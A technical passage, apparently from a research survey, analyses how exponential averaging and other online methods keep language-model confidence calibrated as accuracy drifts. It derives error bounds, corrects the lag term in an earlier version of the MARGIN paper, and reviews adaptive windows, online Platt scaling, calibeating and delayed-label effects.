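Noise in the corrected confidence often cancels within a bin. Suppose accuracy is constant at 0.75 and α is 0.005. The corrected confidence then fluctuates with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and about 98% of its values fall in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8. Values above 0.75 offset those below it, so the bin's mean confidence is almost exactly right. ECE is therefore close to zero, apart from sampling error, even though a typical confidence is off by 1.7 points.

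Errors from lag can also cancel if the drift changes direction. When accuracy falls steadily and then recovers, the corrected confidence is too high during the fall and too low during the recovery. Pooled ECE then understates these errors, but windowed ECE still shows them.

When drift is steady and in one direction, errors cannot cancel in this way. The corrected confidence is wrong by the lag on average, so ECE is at least the lag, by Afrin and Shihab's lower bound. With δ = 0.001, α = 0.04 and *v* = 0.16, the ECE of a long stream lies between 2.5 and 8.2 points.

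The upper figure is too high even for the tracking error, because it adds lag and noise as if the noise always pushed in the direction of the lag. The noise is not biased in either direction, so the root mean square of the total error is √(lag² + noise²), which is also an upper bound on the mean absolute error. Using this bound lowers the upper figure in this example from 8.2 to 6.2 points.

### The smoothing rate that minimises the bound

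For small α, 2 − α is close to 2, and the bound is approximately δ/α + √(α*v*/2). Setting its derivative to zero gives α³ = 8δ²/*v*, so

$$\alpha^*=2\left(\frac{\delta^2}{v}\right)^{1/3},\qquad \text{smallest bound}=1.5\,(\delta v)^{1/3}$$

At the best α, the noise is twice the lag. With *v* = 0.16, a drift rate of 0.001 gives a best α of about 0.037 and a bound near 8 percentage points. A rate of 0.0001 gives about 0.008 and a bound near 4 points. The table shows the bound, in percentage points, for other values of α.

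| α | Noise | Lag, δ = 0.001 | Bound, δ = 0.001 | Lag, δ = 0.0001 | Bound, δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.02 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.04 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 8.2 | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| 0.08 | 8.2 | 1.3 | 9.4 | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| 0.16 | 11.8 | 0.6 | 12.4 | 0.1 | 11.9 |
| 0.32 | 17.5 | 0.3 | 17.8 | 0.0 | 17.5 |

The bound changes little near its minimum. At the faster drift rate, any α from 0.02 to 0.08 keeps it within about 16% of its smallest value, so a rough guess at δ is often good enough. Far from the minimum, the bound grows quickly, and it grows fastest when α is much too small for the drift.

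The bound grows with the cube root of the drift rate, so drift has to be eight times slower to halve the bound. Checking answers eight times as often has the same effect, because accuracy then changes an eighth as much between checks.

In the earlier example, the service's accuracy falls by 20 points over eight months, and *v* = 0.16. If the service checks 1,000 answers a month, the smallest bound is 2.4 points, at α = 0.003. If it checks ten, the smallest bound is 11 points, at α = 0.068. A fixed map that was right at the start would be off by 10 points on average over those eight months, so forgetting clearly helps during the decline if the service checks 1,000 answers a month. With ten checks, the simple bound guarantees no gain during the decline, and the tighter root-mean-square bound is still 8 points. Forgetting then helps mainly after accuracy has stopped falling, because the average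 catches up while the fixed map stays 20 points too high.

Minimising the mean squared error instead of the sum gives a smaller α, (4δ²/*v*)^{1/3}. At a drift rate of 0.001, α is 0.029 rather than 0.037, and the root-mean-square error is 5.9 points. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) reach this formula in *When and How Does Muon Precondition?*, a study of an algorithm for training language models that uses an exponential average to smooth the direction of each training step.

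Chen and colleagues also prove that when signals differ in their ratio of squared drift rate to noise variance, one shared α is strictly worse than a separate α for each signal. With nine models and three bands, MARGIN tracks 27 averages and uses α = 0.04 for all of them, including those for bands that rarely receive an answer and therefore drift more between updates. A single α is unlikely to suit all 27, although error changes little near the best α, which limits the added error for averages with similar drift rates.

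### Drift that wanders

Accuracy may wander rather than move steadily in one direction, for example when the mix of questions changes unpredictably from day to day. A simple model of this is a random walk, in which each observation changes accuracy by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance *q*. The expected squared gap just before an outcome, *M*, then settles where

$$M=(1-\alpha)^2M+\alpha^2v+q$$

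The update shrinks the old gap, the new outcome adds noise, and accuracy takes another random step. Solving for *M* gives (*q* + α²*v*)/(α(2 − α)), which for small α is about *q*/(2α) + α*v*/2. The best α is then about √(*q*/*v*), with a root-mean-square error of about (*qv*)^{1/4}. This α is also the approximate long-run gain of a Kalman filter, the standard estimator for a quantity that follows a random walk with known variances. In Singh's comparison of several methods on simulated drifting data, a Kalman filter with estimated noise levels was the strongest competitor among those not given privileged information about the drift.

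A random walk with *q* = 0.0001 typically moves accuracy by 10 points over 100 answers, as much as a linear drift of 0.001 per answer. With *v* = 0.16, the best α is about 0.025, which gives a root-mean-square error of 6.3 points.

If accuracy typically moves only 1 point over 100 answers, the best α falls tenfold, to 0.0025, for the random walk, but only to 0.008 for linear drift. Random steps partly cancel, so a long memory does less harm under the random walk than under linear drift, where every step goes the same way.

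Mistaking steady drift for a random walk therefore raises the bound on calibration error. With α = 0.0025 and a linear drift of 0.0001, the lag is 4 points and the bound is 5.4 points, compared with a bound of 3.8 points at the right α. Choosing α requires knowing how persistent past changes in accuracy were, as well as how large.

### The bound in the first version of MARGIN

The first version of Armstrong's paper, from May 2026, includes a similar bound with the same noise term, but it gives the tracking lag as δ/(2α), about half the correct value. The proof places the exponential average's centre of mass about 1/(2α) steps in the past and multiplies that age by the drift rate.

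The mean age is in fact (1 − α)/α, or about 1/α. An age of 1/(2α) is about right for a plain average of the last 1/α outcomes. At α = 0.04, that plain average covers 25 outcomes with a mean age of 12, while the exponential average has a mean age of 24. The published bound therefore combines the noise of a 49-outcome plain average with roughly the lag of a 25-outcome one, a combination that no single plain average has.

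Fast drift gives a counterexample to the bound. Let α be 0.04 and let accuracy fall by 0.01 per answer. The published lag is 0.125 and the noise is at most 0.071, so the bound is at most 0.196, whatever the accuracy. The true lag after each update tends to 0.01 × 0.96/0.04 = 0.24. The mean absolute error is at least as large as the lag, so it must eventually exceed the bound.

The expected lag can exceed the stated total before drift takes accuracy outside the range of 0 to 1. If accuracy and the average both start at 0.95, the lag passes this total after 42 answers, when accuracy is 0.53. After 90 answers, accuracy is 0.05 and the lag is 0.234.

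With a longer memory, much slower drift is enough to break the bound. At α = 0.005 and δ = 0.001, the lag approaches 19.9 points, while the published total is at most 12.5. With the paper's default α of 0.04 and the same drift, the published total holds, but only because adding lag and noise overstates their combined effect. For *v* = 0.16, the published total is 7.0 points and the true root-mean-square error is 6.2.

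Three derivations from other fields support the larger lag.

- Chen and colleagues calculate the mean of an exponential average of a linearly drifting signal exactly. In the notation used here, its lag is δ(1 − α)/α.
- Bai and Chu reach the same expression as an upper bound for yes-or-no outcomes. They take the worst-case variance of 0.25, for which the squared-error optimum (4δ²/*v*)^{1/3} becomes (16δ²)^{1/3}, and this is the value they find.
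- Singh obtains a best forgetting rate of the same form, again with a factor of 4 in front of the squared drift rate. If the lag were only δ/(2α), the factor would be 1.

The mistake does more harm by understating the error bound than by leading to the wrong α. Armstrong's conclusion that the best α grows as δ^{2/3} is still correct, because halving the lag changes only the constant. For δ = 0.001 and *v* = 0.16, minimising the published bound gives an α of 0.023 instead of 0.037. At α = 0.023, the published bound is 6.5 points, but the corrected bound is 8.6. Using α = 0.037 would lower the corrected bound only to 8.1.

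The revision of 8 October 2026 omits the proposition. Its one remaining theorem shows that an average that moves at different speeds after right and wrong answers is biased when accuracy is constant. Armstrong states that this result does not establish which average has the smallest squared error when accuracy changes. The revision keeps the general point that a larger α tracks change faster and adds noise, but gives no formula linking either effect to the drift rate.

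### The average error after an abrupt shift

An abrupt shift produces a large lag that fades. If accuracy jumps by *J*, the first prediction afterwards is off by *J*, the next by *J*(1 − α) on average, and so on. The first version of Armstrong's paper gives this decay correctly. Averaging it over the first *N* predictions after the jump gives

$$\frac{J\,\bigl(1-(1-\alpha)^N\bigr)}{\alpha N}$$

The revision contains data to compare with this formula. Armstrong let MARGIN learn from HumanEval, moved it to the harder BigCodeBench tasks without resetting its averages, and measured ECE on the new tasks for seven values of α. The nine models tested gave 1,190 usable answers on BigCodeBench, about 132 each.

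The calculation in the next table is independent of Armstrong's analysis. It assumes that every model's accuracy suddenly drops by 0.65, from 0.95 to 0.30, which makes *v* equal to 0.21 after the shift. All figures in the table except α are in percentage points.

| α | Measured ECE | Average lag from the formula | Noise | Lag plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 47.1 | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 35.6 | 36 | 3 | 39 |
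| 0.02 | 22.7 | 23 | 5 | 28 |
| 0.04 | 13.1 | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| 0.08 | 10.4 | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| 0.16 | 11.6 | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| 0.32 | 16.3 | 2 | 20 | 22 |

For the first four values of α, the average lag alone is within about a point of the measured ECE. At the remaining values, the lag keeps shrinking, but the measured ECE rises again because of noise. The sum of lag and noise is an upper bound, and it is 3 to 6 points above the measured ECE in every row. Both are smallest at α = 0.08.

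The size of the assumed jump scales every value in the lag column, so a match at one value of α would prove little. The ratios between rows are better evidence because they do not depend on the jump size. Between α = 0.005 and α = 0.04, the formula predicts a fall by a factor of 3.9, and the measured ECE fell by a factor of 3.6.

The first version of the paper also provides some support for a jump of about this size. In that version, maps fitted once before the same shift had an ECE of 62 to 63 points after it, and the error of a fixed map equals the change in accuracy. A jump of 0.626 would give lags of 46, 35, 22 and 12 points for the first four rows.

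The calculation treats each model's answers as one stream with one average, whereas MARGIN uses three bands and blends each band's correction with the model's overall one. This difference probably matters little here, because on the similar move from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, to BigCodeBench, using one, two or five bands instead of three changed ECE by at most 0.2 points. The calculation also assumes that every model's accuracy fell by the same amount, which is more doubtful because the nine models differ in ability.

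### Milder shifts favour a smaller α

Armstrong repeated the sweep for four other changes of task. Two of them, HumanEval to HumanEval+ and MBPP to MBPP+, keep the same programs and confidences but apply stricter tests, so some programs that had passed now fail. The third goes from grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (MATH). The fourth goes from science and technology questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to business questions in its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The table gives ECE, in percentage points, after each change.

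| α | MBPP to MBPP+ | HumanEval to HumanEval+ | GSM8K to MATH | MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.02 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.04 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.16 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.32 | 13.3 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 7.4 |

On MBPP+, ECE is lowest at α = 0.02, though the difference between 0.02 and 0.04 could be due to chance. The same formula fits the slow end of this sweep. With 224 answers per model and a jump of 0.12, chosen to match the first value, it gives 7.2, 4.8 and 2.6 points, and the measured values are 7.2, 4.5 and 2.7. At α = 0.32, ECE is 13.3 points on MBPP+ and 16.3 on BigCodeBench. The jumps assumed for the two benchmarks differ by a factor of five, but with such a short memory nearly all the error is noise, which does not depend on the jump.

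The earlier formula for linear drift also gives the best α for a jump. When α*N* is well above 1, the average lag after a jump is close to *J*/(α*N*), the same as for a steady drift of *J*/*N* per answer. With *J*/*N* as the drift rate, the best α is about 0.10 for BigCodeBench and, with *v* = 0.16, about 0.024 for MBPP+. The lowest measured errors are at the nearest tested values, 0.08 and 0.02.

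No fixed α is best for both shifts. Raising α from 0.04 to 0.08 lowers ECE by 2.7 points on the shift from HumanEval to BigCodeBench but increases it by 2.2 points on MBPP+. MARGIN's default is 0.04, but Armstrong does not present it as the best value for other workloads.

Neither sweep tests the bound for gradual drift, because the task set changed all at once in both. The same is true of a similar sweep whose U shape the first version of the paper took as confirmation of the bound. A fading lag plus steady noise produces that shape whether the lag under gradual drift is δ/α or half that.

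An experiment could distinguish the correct lag from the published one by gradually replacing HumanEval tasks with BigCodeBench tasks. If accuracy changed by 0.65, spread evenly over 650 answers per model, δ would be 0.001. At α = 0.04, the correct lag would be 2.5 points and the published lag 1.25, a difference too small to separate easily from the noise. At α = 0.005, the corrected confidence should be about 19 points too high by the end, whereas the published formula gives a lag of 10 points.

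## Online calibration when the drift rate is unknown

The best smoothing rate α depends on the drift rate δ, which a service's operators rarely know in advance. Measuring δ is difficult because each answer gives a single right-or-wrong outcome, and accuracy may have changed by the next answer. Some methods avoid estimating δ by using the outcomes to choose how much history to average. Others have guarantees that hold for any sequence of outcomes, without assumptions about drift. But these guarantees are either relative to the best fixed map or about calibration over the whole stream, so confidence can still be badly wrong at a given moment.

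### Adaptive windows

A correction can average the last *r* outcomes equally instead of weighting them exponentially. Under steady drift, the lag is about δ*r*/2 and the noise is √(*v*/*r*). The best window length is (*v*/δ²)^{1/3}, which gives the same error bound as the best exponential average. With δ = 0.001 and *v* = 0.16, the best window holds 54 outcomes.

*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) states the trade-off without assuming steady drift. Let Δ_r be the largest difference between accuracy now and accuracy at any point in the last *r* answers. Estimating current accuracy from those *r* answers then gives an expected error of order 1/√*r* + Δ_r. In the worst case, no method can improve on the error at the best *r* by more than a constant factor.

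*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) presents an algorithm that gets close to the best *r* without estimating the drift, even though finding the best *r* seems to require knowing Δ_r. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with *r* = 1, the newest outcome.
2. Compare the average of the last *r* outcomes with the average of the last 2*r*.
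3. If the difference is below a threshold based on the noise, double *r* and compare again.
4. Otherwise stop, and use the last *r* outcomes.

Doubling the window from *r* to 2*r* answers always reduces the noise, and it increases the drift error by at most the difference between the two windows' true averages. If that difference is small compared with the noise, the longer window is no worse. If it is large, accuracy at some point in the last 2*r* answers must have been far from its current value, so no window of that length or longer can be trusted.

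Suppose accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.5 exactly 256 answers ago. Up to *r* = 128, the two averages differ only by chance. At *r* = 256, the shorter window averages about 0.5 and the longer one about 0.7, a gap of 20 percentage points. Chance typically accounts for about 2 of those points, so a sensible threshold would stop the algorithm there and exclude every outcome from before the drop.

With probability at least 99%, the error is at most a constant times

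$$\min_{r}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt r}+\sqrt{\frac{\log\log r}{r}}+\Delta_r\right]$$

The middle term is the error added by testing many windows, and it grows very slowly relative to the first. If accuracy never changes, the window keeps growing and the error shrinks towards zero, whereas the noise in an exponential average never disappears.

The hidden constant is a serious obstacle in practice. Mazzetto and Upfal set the threshold at four times a cautious bound on the noise. For right-or-wrong outcomes and a 5% chance of failure, this is about 102 points for *r* = 256 and 51 points for *r* = 1,024. The two averages cannot differ by more than 50 points, because they share the newest *r* outcomes. The published test therefore cannot stop before *r* = 2,048, and in the example it would miss the 40-point drop. A usable version needs a separate window for each confidence band and a much lower threshold,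 which the proof does not cover. The proof also assumes independent outcomes.

### Online Platt scaling

Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, keep the logistic curve of ordinary Platt scaling but update its slope *a* and intercept *b* after every outcome. If *s_t* is the raw confidence, the corrected confidence is

$$c_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_t\,\ell_t+b_t)}},\qquad \ell_t=\log\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

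This is logistic regression with one input, the log-odds ℓ_t. The method starts from *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which leave confidence unchanged. When the outcome *X_t* arrives, it computes the gradient of the log loss, *g_t* = (*c_t* − *X_t*)(ℓ_t, 1), and takes a step

$$(a_{t+1},b_{t+1})=(a_t,b_t)-10\,A_t^{-1}g_t,\qquad A_t=A_{t-1}+g_tg_t^{\top}$$

The matrix *A*₀ is 100 times the identity, and a final rule keeps (*a*, *b*) within 100 of the origin. If the first answer has a confidence of 0.9 and is wrong, the slope falls to 0.81 and the intercept to −0.09, so a confidence of 0.9 on the next answer is lowered to 0.85. If the first answer had been right, the 0.9 would have risen only to 0.905.

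Because *A_t* adds up all past gradients, the steps shrink as outcomes accumulate. The method keeps learning but has no explicit mechanism for forgetting older outcomes. Online Platt scaling can also take steps of constant size, as Armstrong's version does, and older outcomes then lose influence.

The guarantee concerns regret, which is the method's total log loss minus that of the best single pair (*a*, *b*), chosen with hindsight. Let *T* be the number of answers and *B* the largest allowed value of √(*a*² + *b*²) for the comparison map. If raw confidence stays between 0.01 and 0.99, Gupta and Ramdas show that for any sequence of outcomes

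$$\text{regret}\;\le\;2\,(e^{B}+10B)\log T+1$$

With *B* = 2, this bound allows an average excess loss of 0.38 per answer after 1,000 answers. That is weak, since a constant confidence of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69. After 10,000 answers, the bound falls to 0.05.

A method with zero regret can still have large calibration errors, because the best fixed map may be poor. In the earlier example, where accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.5 halfway through 2,000 answers, the best fixed map outputs 0.7 throughout. A method that matched it would have no regret but would be off by 20 percentage points in both halves. Gupta and Ramdas suggest that algorithms with low regret on the most recent data might do better under drift.

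They also point out two problems that can occur without gradual drift. If accuracy doesn't follow a logistic curve across confidence values, even the best Platt map is miscalibrated. An opponent who sees each confidence before choosing the outcome can also defeat any method that doesn't randomize, by making the answer right when confidence is at most 0.5 and wrong when it is higher. Each confidence is then off by at least 50 points in the same direction as nearby confidences, so the errors don't cancel and ECE is at least 50 points.

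### Calibeating by tracking

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, ask how to improve a forecaster's calibration without losing its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. They start from a standard split of the Brier score into two parts:

- The refinement score is the variance of outcomes among answers with the same confidence.
- The calibration score is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy.

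If a model always reports a confidence of 0.9 and is right 70% of the time, its Brier score is 0.25, the sum of a refinement score of 0.21 and a calibration score of 0.04. Replacing 0.9 with 0.7 in hindsight reduces the calibration score to zero and leaves the refinement score unchanged. Calibeating means achieving nearly the same reduction online.

Tracking replaces each confidence with the accuracy of earlier answers that had the same confidence. It is in effect histogram binning, updated after each answer, with all past outcomes weighted equally. Foster and Hart show that, for any sequence of outcomes, using the past average for the *i*-th answer at a given confidence, instead of the final average, adds at most 1/*i* to the total squared error. Over *n* answers at that confidence, these additions sum to at most ln *n* + 1. With ten confidence values, the Brier score exceeds the refinement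 score by at most 0.056 after 1,000 answers and 0.008 after 10,000.

The benchmark is again a fixed map, which gives each confidence its average accuracy over the whole stream. If accuracy drops from 0.9 to 0.5 after 1,000 answers, tracking outputs 0.77 at 500 answers after the drop and still outputs 0.70 at 1,000 answers after it. Foster and Hart note that a tracked forecast need not be calibrated itself, and in this example its pooled ECE would be about 14 points.

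*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that calibeating is exactly as hard as achieving low regret against the best constant within each group of equal confidences. This explains why calibeating shares the weakness of online Platt scaling under drift. The paper also shows that the logarithmic rate is the best possible for the Brier score, and gives the first method for yes-or-no outcomes that achieves this rate while remaining calibrated.

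Their technique for combining several forecasters suggests another way to handle an unknown drift rate. A service could run exponential averages with several values of α at once and give more weight to those with lower past losses. The extra loss over the best candidate grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For seven values of α, the standard bound on the total extra squared error is (ln 7)/2, or less than 0.001 per answer over 1,000 answers. Under drift, matching the best candidate is more useful than matching a fixed map, because the candidates discount older answers. However, the bound applies to the Brier score rather than ECE, and only relative to the best single α for the whole stream.

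### Calibeating by hedging

Hedging replaces the running average in each group with a randomized forecast. Gupta and Ramdas use a 1999 algorithm by Foster, which forecasts only the values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. For each value, it tracks how often the event happened when it made that forecast. If this frequency is within 0.05 of the value, the algorithm may forecast that value. If no value qualifies, there must be two neighbouring values where one frequency is too high and the other too low, and the algorithm chooses between those values at random.

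Suppose the event has happened 52% of the time after forecasts of 0.45, and 44% of the time after forecasts of 0.55. The first frequency is 2 points above its permitted range, and the second is 6 points below. The algorithm then forecasts 0.45 with probability 0.75 and 0.55 with probability 0.25. If the event happens, the first error grows if the forecast was 0.45, and the second shrinks if it was 0.55. If the event doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. The probabilities balance the expected harm and benefit, weighted by the sizes of the existing errors, so an opponent who chooses the outcome can't systematically increase those errors.

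Gupta and Ramdas combine this with online Platt scaling by sorting the corrected confidences into ten bins and running a separate copy of Foster's algorithm in each. For bins of width ε, they prove that expected ECE after *T* answers is at most ε/2 + 2/(ε√*T*), whatever the outcomes. With ten bins, this bound is 25 percentage points after 10,000 answers and 11 after 100,000. Tracking has no comparable guarantee of calibration, but it did better in their experiments.

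### Tests on drifting data

Gupta and Ramdas simulated 6,000 observations, trained a classifier on the first 1,000 and applied online Platt scaling to its outputs on the rest. In the simulation with drifting inputs, the average input moved from 0 to 24, while the true probability of a positive outcome switched between 0.1 and 0.9 every five units. Platt scaling changed the predictions little at observations 1,501 to 2,000, where the classifier still worked well. By observations 3,500 to 4,000, the classifier's predictions no longer matched the true probabilities, and the scaling could only improve them slightly by making them more cautious, between 0.2 and 0.4. By observations 5,500 to 6,000, the classifier's predictions were the reverse of the truth. The scaling learned a negative slope, which flipped the predictions and restored high accuracy and good calibration.

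In the simulation with drifting labels, the share of positive outcomes fell from 95% to 5%. In the simulation with drifting accuracy, the input distribution stayed the same, but the true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 moved towards 0.5 over 5,000 observations. The uncorrected classifier got steadily worse in both simulations, while online Platt scaling adapted to the drift.

Two further simulations compared online Platt scaling with refitting an ordinary Platt map every 500 observations on all the outcomes so far. In one, ten inputs varied mainly along a direction that rotated by 180 degrees. In the other, the share of positive outcomes rose from 50% to 90%. Refitting did much worse than online Platt scaling in both, and adding tracking to online Platt scaling gave the lowest ECE. Refitting on all past outcomes doesn't forget either, so this comparison provides little evidence about the value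 of forgetting. The drift also begins with the first observation in all five simulations, so none tests how well the method responds after a long stable period.

For real data, the researchers took four public datasets and induced drift by sorting the rows.

| Dataset | Sorted by | Training rows | Rows between refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | age | 1,000 | 500 |
| Credit default | sex | 1,000 | 500 |
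| Customer churn | location | 1,000 | 500 |
| Fetal health | acceleration | 626 | 100 |

The results are averages over 100 runs with a random forest of 1,000 trees as the classifier. Online Platt scaling had lower ECE than the raw classifier, a Platt map fitted once and a periodically refitted one, though the refitted map came close. Adding tracking lowered ECE further by a clear margin, and the combination was the best method on all four datasets. It was still the best when the rows were shuffled to remove the drift, although the differences between the other methods were smaller. Doubling or halving the bin width didn't change the ranking.

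Tracking could have improved calibration by making the forecasts less informative. To check this, Gupta and Ramdas measured sharpness, the average squared frequency of positive outcomes across bins, which is higher when the bins separate likely events from unlikely ones. The loss of sharpness stayed below 0.005 on three of the four drifting datasets. Their theorem bounds this loss at about 0.12 for 5,000 answers.

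These results support updating the calibration map online over fitting it once, but they come from ordinary classifiers, not language models. The ECE reported for the real data is also computed over all the answers together, so the calibration error on recent answers could be larger.

### Calibration for any sequence of outcomes

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomizes can become calibrated on any sequence of events, even without any information about them. No deterministic method can do this. The result holds even if an opponent who knows the method and all past forecasts chooses the outcomes, as long as the opponent chooses each one without seeing the current random draw.

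Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof with an explicit constant.

1. Imagine that the forecaster knows the true probability of each outcome, given what has happened so far. Rounding it to the nearest of *m* evenly spaced values causes an error of at most 1/(2*m*).
2. Outcomes also differ from their true probabilities by chance. This adds at most ½√(*m*/*T*) to the expected ECE.
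3. If *T* is at least *m*³, each part is at most 1/(2*m*), so expected ECE is at most 1/*m*.
4. The forecaster doesn't actually know the true probabilities. But the minimax theorem for finite games shows that if there is a good reply to every strategy of the opponent, there is also one randomized strategy that is good against all of them.

For 1,000 outcomes, *m* is 10 and the ECE is guaranteed to be at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points, half from rounding and half from chance. A tighter version of the argument gives the same bound with only 760 outcomes. Halving the bound takes eight times as many outcomes. The cube-root law for drift has the same scaling, but the bound here depends on the number of outcomes, not the drift rate.

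Hart's argument proves that a suitable strategy exists but doesn't construct one. Explicit algorithms achieve the same rate up to a constant, so their ECE after 1,000 outcomes is also of order 0.1. Researchers usually state the rate for the cumulative error, ECE multiplied by *T*, which grows as *T*^{2/3}.

The exponent of 2/3 stood for more than two decades. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, proved that a slightly smaller exponent is possible, without giving its value. Their method uses new errors to cancel old ones. Suppose the event has happened more than 30% of the time after forecasts of 0.30, so those forecasts were too low on average. If its next true probability is 0.28, another forecast of 0.30 is slightly too high and offsets part of the earlier error. They turned the problem into a board game in which signs mark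 the direction of uncorrected errors and a good strategy leaves few signs at the end.

The first improvement was again only an existence proof. Zhang's *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) then constructed an algorithm, though its computing time grows roughly as *T*^{3.5}. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson's *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. The best lower bound, from Dagan and colleagues, is of order *T*^{0.54389}. The table converts these rates into ECE, in percentage points, with every unknown constant set to 1.

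| Result | Cumulative error | 1,000 outcomes | 1,000,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical upper bound | *T*^{0.6667} | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| Dai and Fishelson's upper bound | *T*^{0.6629} | 9.7 | 0.95 |
| Dagan and colleagues' lower bound | *T*^{0.5439} | 4.3 | 0.18 |

The recent progress matters for theory, but it would barely change ECE in practice, even if the constants were equally good.

Part of the difficulty is that ECE can jump when forecasts change slightly. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) shows that, for a smoother measure that lets errors at nearby forecasts offset each other, the best achievable cumulative error over *T* outcomes grows as √*T*. For a closely related measure, the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated forecasts, the paper cites a method without randomization that guarantees a total of at most 2√*T* + 1, which averages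 at most 6.4 percentage points per answer over 1,000 outcomes.

### Pooled calibration and current accuracy

All these guarantees concern pooled ECE, which can be low while windowed ECE is high. A forecaster can therefore meet them without forgetting, by predicting close to the long-run average.

Gupta and Ramdas ran Foster's hedging algorithm by itself on hourly rain records from Pittsburgh for 2008 to 2012. After about 2,000 observations it forecast 0.35 every time, close to the average frequency of 0.37. The forecast was nearly calibrated but useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella.

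A guarantee that holds at every moment, not only at the end, gives some protection over long stretches. The error over a stretch is at most the cumulative error at its end plus the cumulative error at its start. If the cumulative error is *T*^{2/3}, a method that has seen a million outcomes could be off by up to about 19 points over the last 100,000. Over the last 20,000, the bound rises to 99 points, so it gives almost no protection.

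A long record of good calibration can delay the response to a drop in accuracy. Suppose Foster's algorithm has forecast 0.85 for 1,000 answers, 88% of them right, and accuracy then falls to 50%. Its rule lets it keep forecasting 0.85 until the overall accuracy of answers given that forecast falls below 80%, which takes about 267 more answers. Pooled ECE is then 5 points, although the new answers have been 35 points overconfident. If the drop came after 10,000 answers instead of 1,000, the delay could last ten times as long. An exponential average with α = 0.04 would lag the new accuracy by less than 2 points after about 73 answers in either case.

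## When correctness labels are late, partial or missing

A correction that learns from outcomes can forget only as fast as new outcomes replace old ones. The lag formula δ/α assumes that each outcome arrives before the next confidence estimate. In practice, a bug may surface weeks after a model wrote the code, or reviewers may check only one answer in ten, and the rest may never be checked.

### Late labels

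Suppose every outcome arrives *d* answers late. The average available for answer *t* is then the one that a service without the delay would have used for answer *t* − *d*. Under steady drift, that average already trailed the accuracy of its own time by δ/α. Accuracy has since moved by another δ*d*, so the lag is

$$\delta\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+d\right)$$

Late labels don't make the average noisier, because it still uses the same number of outcomes, but they do increase its lag. With α = 0.04 and δ = 0.001, the lag is 2.5 percentage points with no delay, 5 points if labels arrive 25 answers late, and 12.5 points if they arrive 100 answers late.

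The added error δ*d* equals the change in accuracy during the delay, so neither changing α nor checking more answers can reduce it, and the best α is the same as before. In the earlier example of a service whose accuracy falls by 20 points over eight months, labels that come a month late add 2.5 points of lag whether the service checks ten answers a month or 1,000. At 1,000 answers a month, this doubles the smallest bound, from 2.4 to 4.9 points.

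If accuracy follows a random walk with variance *q* per answer, a delay of *d* answers adds *qd* to the expected squared error. In the earlier example, with *q* = 0.0001 and α = 0.025, a delay of 100 answers raises the root-mean-square error from 6.3 to 11.8 points.

If labels arrive *d* answers late, a correction stays as wrong as a fixed map for *d* extra answers after an abrupt shift before it starts to recover. In the calculation for the move from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, a delay of 25 answers would double the average lag at α = 0.04, from 12 to 24 points. No published measurement tests this. The October revision of Armstrong's paper mentions a delay analysis but reports no results from it.

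Delays can also differ between right and wrong answers. Suppose a service gives 100 answers a day, users report wrong ones immediately, and a right one counts as right only after 30 days without a complaint. If accuracy drops from 90% to 50%, the service receives 50 new failures a day but still 90 successes from a month ago, so accuracy appears to be 64%. If accuracy stays at 90% and traffic doubles, the service receives 20 failures and 90 successes a day, so accuracy appears to be 82%. Waiting 30 days before using any outcome removes this bias but increases *d*.

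### Checking only some answers

If a service checks a random fraction *p* of its answers, each answer removes on average a share *p*α of the gap between the running average and current accuracy, while drift still adds δ. The gap stops growing at δ/(*p*α). At α = 0.04, the average reaches back 25 checked answers, which is 250 answers if the service checks one in ten. At 50 answers a day, that is five days, compared with half a day if the service checks every answer.

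Accuracy moves further between updates, here by δ/*p*, so the best α is larger, as with a confidence band that receives few answers. With δ = 0.0001 and *v* = 0.16, checking one answer in ten instead of all of them raises the bound at α = 0.01 from 3.8 to 12.8 points. Raising α to 0.037 lowers the bound to about 8 points.

A service may have to choose between checking everything slowly and checking a sample quickly. The table gives the smallest bound for each option, in percentage points, with *v* = 0.16.

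| Checking | δ = 0.0001 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer, at once | 4 | 8 |
| Every answer, 200 answers late | 6 | 28 |
| One answer in ten, at once | 8 | 18 |

More labels are better under slow drift, and prompter labels are better under fast drift.

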